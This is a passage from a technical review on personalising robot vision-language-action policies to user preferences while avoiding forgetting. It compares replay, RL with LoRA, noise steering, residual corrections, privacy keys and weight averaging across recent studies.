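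Li and colleagues compared four training sets of about 2,250 demonstrations each to find out which data help. Three sets spread the demonstrations over two, three or five kitchen layouts, and performance improved with the number of layouts, even though each layout had fewer demonstrations. The fourth set covered three layouts but included the same tasks without any preference, and training on it worked better than training on the ordinary three-layout set. The researchers suggest that these matched demonstrations help the policy separate the preference from the task and the scene. Without them, the policy could learn to hold objects by the handle in a particular kitchen, regardless of the request. The paper plots these results without giving values, so the size of each gain is uncertain. Performance remained low when both the layout and the task were new, even with more data.

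Users also have several preferences at once. After learning two preferences separately, the policy satisfied both together in 25.0% of attempts, compared with 58.3% on the tasks, preferences and layouts it had trained on. For the reverse test, Li and colleagues trained the policy on preference A alone and on A and B together, then asked for B alone. It completed the task in 37.5% of attempts and scored zero for preference satisfaction. The percentages are consistent with only 24 attempts per test, in which case the 95% Wilson interval for the 25.0% runs from 12% to 45%.

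The failure to isolate B matters for anyone who records their own demonstrations. If a person works slowly and uses the handle in every demonstration, the robot may be unable to drop one of those habits later. It is safer to record each preference separately, along with the combinations the user expects to need.

### Three studies that seem to disagree

Most research on forgetting in VLAs studies policies that learn new tasks in sequence, which is only indirect evidence about preferences. A new task has its own instruction and goal, while a preference changes how the robot moves under the same instruction and goal. Forgetting might be milder for preferences because most of the skill carries over, or worse because the policy has to learn different actions for nearly the same images and words.

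Three studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, from March, trained π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 on each of the four LIBERO task sets, ten tasks in a row. Using a technique called experience replay, the researchers kept 1,000 recorded moments from every earlier task, about 20% of its data, and trained on old and new data equally often. The average forgetting score was −1.6 points for π0, which means it got slightly better at old tasks, and 2.7 points for GR00T. Three small policies without robot pretraining lost between 13 and 25 points.

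In the same month, *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) reported little forgetting without any old data. The team used reinforcement learning with LoRA to train OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts several actions at a time. The policy practised five simulated tasks in turn and received a reward only when it succeeded. It lost 0.3 and 1.0 points on two sets of LIBERO tasks and gained 2.4 points on a third. Success on tasks it never practised also rose by three to six points.

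The third study, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, came out in May and used real robot arms. π0.5 learned five one-armed tasks, such as hanging up a cup and folding a towel, from 500 demonstrations each, and separately five two-armed tasks from 300 each. When it was trained on one task after another without replay, it lost 81.0 points on the one-armed tasks and 68.6 on the two-armed tasks, on a scale that gives credit for partial progress. The paper gives three reasons why simulated tests would overstate resistance to forgetting: the simulated tasks are too alike, VLAs may have seen the benchmark's data during pretraining, and the tests used information about future tasks to scale the robot's actions.

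### What explains the disagreement

All three studies also ran the comparison missing from the others' headline results. The table lists the results of that comparison, and a negative number means that performance on old tasks improved.

| Policy and tasks | Training | Old data | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, ten simulated tasks | Imitation | None | 69.6 |
| π0, ten simulated tasks | Imitation | About 20% of each old task | −0.7 |
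| GR00T N1.5, ten simulated tasks | Imitation | None | 75.2 |
| GR00T N1.5, ten simulated tasks | Imitation | About 20% of each old task | 0.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, five simulated tasks | Imitation | None | 78.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, five simulated tasks | Reinforcement learning | None | 0.3 |
| π0.5, five real one-armed tasks | Imitation | None | 81.0 |
| π0.5, five real one-armed tasks | Imitation | 100 demonstrations in total | −1.5 |

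Imitation without old data caused severe forgetting every time, both in simulation and on real arms. Adding old data removed the forgetting in both settings. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the π0 and GR00T figures average the loss over all later stages of training and the others use only the final policy, but this matters little given gaps of 70 points.

The difference between simulation and reality therefore explains very little of the gap. The May paper compares its losses without replay to the March study's simulated results with replay. The May paper's other objections may be correct without accounting for the gap. If similar tasks, familiar data or knowledge of future tasks were enough to prevent forgetting in simulation, π0 would not have lost 70 points there. The ten tasks in that row are also very similar, since each involves picking up a grocery item and placing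 it in a basket.

Similarity may even have made the forgetting worse. A policy that has just been trained on picking up the milk could learn to go for the milk whatever the instruction, since the instruction never changes during that training. A policy trained on a single preference could likewise learn to apply it whatever the instruction, which is another reason to include demonstrations without the preference.

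Real arms do not seem to need more old data either. In the May study, keeping only one demonstration of each earlier task cut the loss from 81 points to 9. The nearest equivalent in simulation is 100 recorded moments per task, roughly the length of one LIBERO demonstration. With that much replay, π0 lost between 4 and 23 points, depending on the set of tasks.

Replay, then, accounts for most of the disagreement. The remaining puzzle is how Hu and colleagues avoided forgetting without it.

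### Why reinforcement learning with LoRA forgot so little

Hu and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time from their method, using the set of tasks on which it had lost 0.3 points.

Replacing reinforcement learning with imitation of 432 demonstrations raised the loss to 78.7 points, and success on unpractised tasks fell from 51.5% to 1.1%. LoRA was still in place, so LoRA alone does not prevent forgetting. Hu and colleagues, building on work by Shenfeld and colleagues, explain that imitation raises the probability of every recorded action, however unlikely the original policy was to choose it. Reinforcement learning reinforces only actions that the robot itself tries, so the policy changes gradually and stays closer to the original.

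Training all the weights instead of using LoRA raised the loss to 40.9 points. Final success was 7.3%, compared with 56.9% before any of this training.

In another of their tests, LoRA at rank 512 produced changes whose average rank was nearly as high as in full training, yet the policy lost only 0.6 points. This is evidence against the obvious interpretation that LoRA protects old skills by limiting the rank of each change.

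| Training | Average effective rank of the change | Size of the change (nuclear norm) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| All weights | 324.7 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

Hu and colleagues point out that full training changed some layers far more than others, and propose that this unevenness caused the damage. But the change was also about ten times as large as with LoRA, which would explain the result equally well. If full training used the learning rate chosen for LoRA, that rate may have been too high.

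The last ingredient was the large pretrained model. A small network with 12 million parameters lost 11.4 points, but this understates the harm, because its success rate fell from about 67% to 13% and it had little left to forget. Hu and colleagues argue that a large network has so many weights that an update for one task rarely touches those on which another depends. They measure the interference as:

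interference = sum over weights of (f × g²) / sum over weights of g²

Here g is the gradient of the new task's loss for a weight, and f is the weight's importance to the earlier training, scaled so that the most important weight has f = 1. The result was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the small network. The scaling makes this comparison less reliable, because a single exceptionally important weight among billions would lower the large model's score. Size alone does not prevent forgetting, since the large models in the previous table forgot about as much as a policy can when they learned by imitation without old data.

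These results may not extend to every preference, because Hu and colleagues chose tasks that the policy could already do some of the time. If the original policy never meets a preference, an all-or-nothing reward would give reinforcement learning nothing to reinforce. They also rewarded success at the task, so their results don't cover a reward for the preference alone. Policies that produce actions by removing noise, as diffusion policies do, also needed tighter limits, such as a lower LoRA rank.

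### How much old data to keep, and how often to use it

Replay requires choosing how many old demonstrations to store and what share of training updates to use them for. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* varied both on real-world tasks with a one-armed robot, with one training run per configuration. The store had a fixed total size, so each task's share shrank as new tasks were added.

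| Demonstrations stored | Share of updates on old data | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| One per old task | 20% | 9.0 |
| About 10 in total | 20% | −0.3 |
| About 100 in total | 5% | 21.1 |
| About 100 in total | 10% | 8.8 |
| About 100 in total | 20% | −1.5 |
| About 100 in total | 50% | −8.7 |

Replaying ten old demonstrations often enough protected the old skills better than replaying a hundred rarely. Someone who has lost most of the original training data can therefore still do a lot to preserve those skills with a few recordings.

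The researchers settled on spending 20% of the updates on old data. Spending half, as in the last row, gave the best score but impaired the learning of new tasks. That score can also be misleadingly high, because it compares each task's final result with the result just after training on it. A task that the robot learned poorly at first and improved later through replay therefore counts as a gain.

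That share did not suit every mixture of tasks. When π0.5 alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks, it lost two-armed skills whenever it trained on one-armed ones. The researchers raised the share of old data to 30% and sampled two-armed demonstrations twice as often as one-armed ones, which reduced the average loss to 2.7 points over ten tasks. Some old skills need more protection than others, and only testing each one shows which.

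Learning the five tasks in sequence with replay also scored higher than training on all of them at once for the same number of updates, by 97.2 to 82.6 with one arm and 97.2 to 83.2 with two. Most of the one-armed difference comes from pressing a button, on which the jointly trained policy scored 33.3. Without that task, the scores are 96.5 and 94.9. The two-armed advantage is spread over all five tasks and is more convincing. An owner can therefore probably use some replay to add a preference to a trained policy without retraining it on everything.

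Changing the scale of the actions can also cause forgetting. A VLA usually outputs numbers in a standard range, and software converts them to movements using statistics from the training data. Suppose the original data contained movements of up to 4 cm per step, so that an output of 1 means 4 cm. If someone records slow demonstrations with movements of up to 1 cm and recalculates the statistics, an output of 1 now means 1 cm. The robot's movements in every old task would then be too short until the network relearned them. On the real arms, keeping the first task's statistics worked better than recalculating them for each new task. Fine-tuning for a preference about speed or distance should therefore keep the original policy's statistics.

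A forgotten skill may be quick to restore. In the March study of π0, the policy regained its best performance on a forgotten task in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small network often needed more steps than it had the first time. But the researchers retrained π0 on all the demonstrations for that task, so this approach requires keeping those demonstrations.

### Losing general knowledge

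A VLA can also lose what its vision-language model knew before it was trained on robot data. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that this training reduced a vision-language model's score on POPE from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image, so guessing would score around 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, but does not show that it could no longer recognise objects. A robot using the model may still be able to pick up objects that it cannot answer questions about.

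A model can also lose robot skill while keeping its general knowledge. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, the vision and language parts of GR00T stayed frozen, which preserved its general knowledge, and only the part that produces actions learned. Without replay, it still lost 75 points of robot skill. In π0, where every part could change, the researchers swapped components between the policies from before and after training on a new task. Inserting the newer vision-language part hurt performance on the old task more than inserting the newer action part. Skill can therefore be lost from either part of a VLA, and a test of general knowledge cannot replace a test of robot tasks.

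*Actions as Language* (2025) attributes the loss of general knowledge to the difference between robot data and the text and images on which the vision-language model was trained. It proposes writing the robot's movements as ordinary sentences, so that the new data resemble the original training data and LoRA can train the model to control the robot with only small changes. This helps someone who is building a VLA from a vision-language model, but not an owner whose VLA already outputs numbers. That owner could instead mix questions about images into the fine-tuning data, as the builders of RT-2 did with web data.

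Whether this is worth doing depends on how the user expresses preferences. Following "Pick it up by the handle" requires little general knowledge, but if the user says only that the mug has just come out of the microwave, the robot must infer that it is hot. Li and colleagues' preference-only policy did poorly on such prompts, although unfamiliar wording could explain that as easily as lost knowledge.

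### Choosing a mixture

Suppose a VLA does ten household tasks, and its owner wants it to pick up mugs by the handle when asked. The owner is willing to record 60 demonstrations. A reasonable first mixture would be:

1. Record the 60 demonstrations in five layouts, 12 in each, with the preference stated in the prompt.
2. Collect 60 demonstrations of the same task in the same layouts with no preference stated. The original policy can produce these itself, if someone discards the failures.
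3. Keep ten original demonstrations of each of the other nine tasks, 90 in all.
4. Spend 60% of the training updates on the preference, 20% on the matched demonstrations and 20% on the other tasks.
5. Keep the original policy's action statistics.

The shares in step 4 have to be set explicitly. If the owner still had 500 demonstrations of each of the nine other tasks and pooled everything, the preference would account for 60 of 4,620 demonstrations, or 1.3% of the updates. With the shares above, getting 4,000 updates on the preference takes about 6,670 updates in total (4,000/0.6), and each of the nine other tasks receives about 150 of them.

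The 20% for other tasks comes from the real-arm experiments. The 20% for matched demonstrations is a guess, since Li and colleagues show that such data help but don't compare different amounts. The owner should therefore expect to adjust the mixture after testing, and the pattern of failures indicates how:

| Result after fine-tuning | Change to the mixture |
|---|---|
| The robot uses the handle even when nobody asks | More updates on matched demonstrations |
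| Mug tasks succeed less often with no preference stated | More updates on matched demonstrations |
| One of the other tasks gets worse | More updates on that task |
| The robot reaches for the handle but often drops the mug | More preference demonstrations, or more updates on them |
| Everything works except in new kitchens | More layouts, with fewer demonstrations in each |

The fourth row describes motion preferences under mixed training, where the robot followed the request but completed fewer tasks. More old data would probably not help there and could make the result worse. If no mixture gives acceptable results on both the preference and the old tasks, the owner can still leave the original weights unchanged and store the preference outside them.

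## Keeping the original policy frozen

If training never changes the original weights, the owner can restore the original policy exactly by switching off whatever they added. The table compares three such designs with two that change the weights but also offer a way to return to the original policy.

| Design | What training changes | What stays frozen | How the original behaviour returns |
|---|---|---|---|
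| Layer on the policy's output | An encoder that alters each action | The whole policy | Bypass the encoder |
| Added correction | A small network that outputs corrections | The whole policy | Set the correction to zero |
| Noise steering | A small network that picks the starting noise | The denoising network | Draw the noise at random again |
| User key | The policy's weights and a key encoder | Nothing | Leave out the key (approximate) |
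| Weight averaging | A copy of the policy | The stored original | Load the original weights |

### A learned layer on the policy's output

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced an early design of this kind, PbARL, in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*. Its starting point is a policy that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and a reward model trained on the user's comparisons. Training then has four steps:

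1. Run the original policy and record its action distribution in each state.
2. Draw ten actions from each distribution and rank them by probability.
3. Pass each action through the encoder, which compresses it and rebuilds a slightly different one, and rank the rebuilt actions by the preference reward.
4. Update the encoder with two main losses. One keeps each rebuilt action close to the original action. The other pulls the action at each place in the policy's ranking towards the action at the same place in the user's ranking.

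The policy's most probable action therefore moves towards the one the user would like best.

The loss that keeps actions close may be weaker than it sounds. As printed, it is the squared distance between the two actions plus max(0, 1 − squared distance). That sum is 1 whenever the squared distance is below 1, so the loss doesn't penalize differences smaller than that. Whether such differences are enough to spoil a grasp depends on the scale of the arm's actions.

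Wang and colleagues tested PbARL on a simulated assistive arm that feeds a person, gives them a drink or scratches an itch. A program simulated neutral, cautious and impatient users, who weighted speed, force and spills differently. It answered 5,000 comparisons for each task and user. One baseline fine-tuned the policy directly on the preference reward alone. Another trained a policy from scratch on that reward plus a rough task reward. The table gives success rates and preference scores, averaged over the three users, with 500 unseen scenarios for each.

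| Task | Original policy | PbARL | Direct fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 90.3% / 13.0 | 85.0% / 53.8 | 72.3% / 47.2 | 40.7% / 14.6 |
| Drinking | 79.3% / 15.0 | 74.3% / 50.5 | 64.7% / 39.6 | 31.3% / 16.2 |
| Scratching | 73.0% / 11.0 | 68.7% / 47.8 | 54.3% / 45.7 | 22.7% / 13.9 |

PbARL reduced the success rate by 2 to 8 points, depending on the task and user, while direct fine-tuning reduced it by 11 to 22. Each figure is based on 500 scenarios, so the gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of scenarios. But direct fine-tuning had neither a KL penalty nor a task reward, so the result doesn't show that freezing the policy works better than fine-tuning with such safeguards. PbARL's drop in success came from the encoder, which altered actions that had worked.

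The preference scores are weaker evidence because they come from the learned reward that both methods trained on. The benchmark's preference formula, which the simulated users judged by, would have been a better measure.

In a user study, a real robot arm fed eight people. Each person compared 10 pairs of real attempts and 190 pairs on video, then rated three attempts per method. They rated PbARL higher than both the original policy and direct fine-tuning on satisfaction and personalisation. They found direct fine-tuning more personal than the original policy but no more satisfying, which Wang and colleagues attribute to lost competence, such as stopping the spoon too far from the mouth. The sample is small and the paper gives no success rates for the real arm, but the ratings suggest that users notice when personalising a robot makes it less competent.

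### Adding a small correction

A simpler design adds a learned correction to each action:

executed action = original action + correction

*Dejavu* (2025) attaches a small network of this kind to a frozen VLA. When the researchers replaced that network with one that ignored the VLA's action and predicted the whole movement, the success rate fell. A small network can adjust a competent policy more easily than it can replace one.

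Limiting the size of the correction may help protect the task, but it suits some preferences better than others. With a limit of 1 cm per step, the robot can grip a mug slightly lower, but it can't slow from 4 cm per step to 1 cm, because that takes a correction of 3 cm. The limit doesn't guarantee success either, since a 1 cm error may be enough to miss a handle. Small corrections can also add up, because the original policy plans again from wherever the arm has ended up, which may be a position its demonstrations didn't cover.

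*CereVLA* (2026) points out that a correction trained to match an expert's action doesn't necessarily help the robot finish the task. It adds a separate check that predicts the consequences of acting with and without the correction, and suppresses the correction when it doesn't help. A similar check on task progress could protect a personalised robot's competence, but the robot would ignore the user's preference whenever the check suppressed the correction.

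### Choosing the starting noise

A diffusion policy can run without adding fresh noise during denoising. The same camera image and starting noise then always lead to the same actions, so the choice of starting noise controls the actions. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSRL, which trains a small network by reinforcement learning to pick the starting noise for each situation. DSRL only has to run the original policy, so it would work even if the manufacturer kept the weights secret.

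Many different noises produce nearly the same action, and one version of DSRL uses this to reduce the practice the robot needs. It learns the value of each action, then works out the value of each noise by running the frozen policy on random noises without moving the robot. On a simulated task, this halved the number of samples needed.

On real arms, a policy's success at putting a cube in a bowl rose from 2 in 10 attempts to 9 in 10 after about 40 practice attempts. With π0 as the frozen policy, success at turning on a toaster rose from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20. Success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 in 20 to 19 in 20, though that gain could be chance. In simulation, DSRL raised π0's success on one LIBERO task from about 20% to nearly 100%, while an added correction trained by reinforcement learning barely helped.

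All of these experiments rewarded the task itself. They show that a frozen policy can behave much better than it usually does, but they do not show that steering it towards a preference preserves task competence. Steering with a flawed reward may reduce that competence, as it did when wrong-drawer failures increased even though the denoiser was frozen.

The main limitation, which Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge, is that a policy trained on very similar demonstrations may offer too few options to choose from. They have no way to tell in advance how much improvement is possible. But the limit applies to each individual decision, so steering could still produce sequences of decisions that the original policy rarely would. For example, a robot that plans ten times per attempt and goes left or right equally often each time would go left all ten times in only one attempt in 1,024. Steering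 could make it do so every time.

Unusual noise can also make the policy produce actions outside its original repertoire, which no demonstrations support. π0 outputs 1,600 numbers at once, so its starting noise is also a vector of 1,600 numbers, whose length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is almost always between 38 and 42. If a steering network picks noise of length 80, it gives the policy an input that almost never occurred in training. According to *LoRN* (2026), one earlier method fixes the length at its typical value for this reason, while another finds a single noise vector that improves the policy in every state. If one vector were enough for a preference, the robot could store each user's style as a short list of numbers.

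Steering can also reduce the variety in a robot's behaviour. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* that direct fine-tuning, corrections and steering all tend to settle on a single way of doing a task. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) reduces the problem by learning a change to the random noise instead of replacing it. In personalisation, the user may want the robot to settle on one way, and with steering the variety returns when the robot draws its noise at random again.

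### Choosing among plans

Some methods leave the noise random and choose or adjust the plans the policy generates. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), a vision-language model picks whichever of six candidate plans best fits the task and the user's preferences. Each decision takes 3.7 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

*RoboPrompt* (2026) lets a person steer a robot with occasional inputs as it works. The paper tests this on three policies, including π0.5, that had learned to put bread in a pot or in either of two toasters. Success rose for all three policies, and more than 95% of the time the robot moved as the person indicated. However, the policies had been trained on all of these targets.

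*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) has the user rank several costs, then adjusts each path the frozen policy proposes to reduce the less important costs without, to a first approximation, increasing the more important ones. It then filters the candidate paths one cost at a time. On a simulated delivery task, both success and compliance with the preference were higher than with the frozen policy alone. The paper states that steering stays near the policy's own proposals and can't reach a goal the policy can't represent.

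The four-outcome example shows how much depends on the criterion. The original policy succeeds in 90% of attempts, meets the preference in 15% and does both in 10%. Suppose the robot draws six complete plans, can foresee the outcome of each, and picks at random among those with the highest score:

| What the score rewards | Success | Preference met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 77.0% | 62.3% | 41.5% |
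| Task and preference | 96.9% | 50.0% | 46.9% |

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave almost the same success rates for the same two rewards, 76.6% and 97.0%. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting but doesn't correct a reward that leaves out the task.

### User keys and privacy

Anyone who can run a personalised robot can see how its owner likes things done. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025) address this in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*. Their method, PRoP, gives each user a key, such as a password. A small encoder turns the key into a list of multipliers, one for each feature entering a layer of the policy:

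layer output = f(W × (multipliers × features) + b)

W and b are the layer's weights and f is its activation function. Training rewards the user's preferred behaviour when the key is right, and the original behaviour when the key is missing, random or slightly wrong.

PRoP starts with the original policy's weights and trains them along with the encoder instead of freezing them, so leaving out the key restores the original behaviour only as well as training has preserved it. Freezing W and training only the encoder would make the policy without a key identical to the original, but multipliers alone might be too limited to express some preferences. Christie and colleagues mixed the preference into the shared weights so that it would be hard to extract without the key. A separate module lacks this protection, because anyone who copies the file can run it.

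The experiments tested PRoP on simulated robots that moved to a goal and on recognising handwritten digits. They compared it with a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input and rebuilds an output from it, and with an ordinary network that took the key as an extra input. Across 100 runs per experiment, PRoP generally followed the personal objective better than these baselines when given the right key, and revealed less of it when given a wrong one. But the policies learned both objectives from scratch, so there is no success rate from before personalisation to compare with. The robots' personal objective was also to reach a different place, which is a new task rather than a preference about the old one.

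When several users shared one digit-recognition network, PRoP's performance stayed steady with up to about 16 users and then declined. The ordinary network did better than PRoP on the original task but failed to learn the users' objectives.

Twelve people then ordered sandwiches from a real arm, which ran each method with the person's key, the same key with one bit changed, and a random key. PRoP matched sandwiches to keys most often on average, though its lead was not statistically significant over every baseline. It leaked significantly less than the autoencoder. The score measured whether the order was right, not how well the arm assembled the sandwich, so the study provides little evidence about core task competence.

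### Averaging the old and new weights

Another approach fine-tunes a copy of the policy and then moves its weights part of the way back. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this RETAIN in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*:

merged weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

This is the same as adding α times the change that fine-tuning made. With LoRA, the owner can get the same effect by scaling the added matrices.

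The RETAIN study fine-tuned a version of π0 on two new tasks for a real arm, wiping a whiteboard and putting plates in a rack, with 50 and 100 demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 70% to 80% in scenes like those in the demonstrations, but averaged 30% to 50% in new scenes. In new scenes, RETAIN scored over 60% on the plates and close to 80% on the whiteboard. On 44 older real-world tasks, it did about as well as the original policy. Mixing original data into the fine-tuning before averaging gave the best results overall.

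The main weakness of this evidence is its small size. Each setting had ten attempts on the new tasks, and unfinished attempts received partial credit. The value of α also matters, because in simulation a merged policy too close to the original hardly ever completed the new task. Yadav and colleagues chose α using one new scene and tested it on two others. Averaging only the language-model part of the VLA worked about as well as averaging everything.

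Averaging differs from stopping training early because the weights followed a curved path during fine-tuning, so the average was unlike any version saved along the way. A lower learning rate preserved more of the old skills, but the policy then did worse on variations of the new task.

In RETAIN, each new task had its own instruction, so the merged policy could keep the old behaviour under the old instructions. If the instruction doesn't state the preference, the original and fine-tuned policies behave differently under the same instruction, and the merged policy could do either or something in between. On the block-pushing task, an in-between route might clip the corner. Yadav and colleagues didn't test this case. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) uses merging to restore the language ability that a VLA lost during robot training.

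### When a frozen policy is enough

Being able to restore the original policy exactly is valuable when several people share a robot or when a failure would be serious. With a shared robot, one person's module can't damage another's. But the original behavior is guaranteed only while the module is off. If a module trained on mugs stays on while the robot handles bowls, it can make the robot worse at handling them, so the software has to switch the module on only in situations where someone has tested it. Switching it off halfway through an attempt may not help if the arm is already in a position the original policy can't recover from.

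The original policy's behaviour is the best guide to whether its weights must change. The owner can run it 100 times and count the attempts that succeed in the preferred way. If there are none, the true rate could still be about 3%. Because steering acts on one decision at a time, it also helps to pause at key moments, such as just before the block-pusher's hand enters the forbidden corner, and draw many plans from the same camera image. If none of 50 plans turns away, steering with ordinary noise probably won't keep the hand out of the corner.

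| What the original policy does | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Sometimes succeeds in the preferred way | Noise steering or choosing among plans, with the task included in the score |
| Offers the right choice at each decision but rarely makes all of them in one attempt | Noise steering |
| Comes close and needs only a small local adjustment | A limited correction or a layer on the output |
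| Never makes the required movement | Fine-tuning with old data mixed in, followed by averaging if old skills suffer |
| Never succeeds in the preferred way because the preference conflicts with the task | Change the request, since neither approach can remove the conflict |

No experiment described here compares all of these designs on the same preference, so the table is based on how they work. A frozen design is usually safer to try first because a failed trial leaves the original policy intact. Fine-tuning a copy gives the same protection if the owner keeps the original file, but the robot then has to switch between two complete policies.
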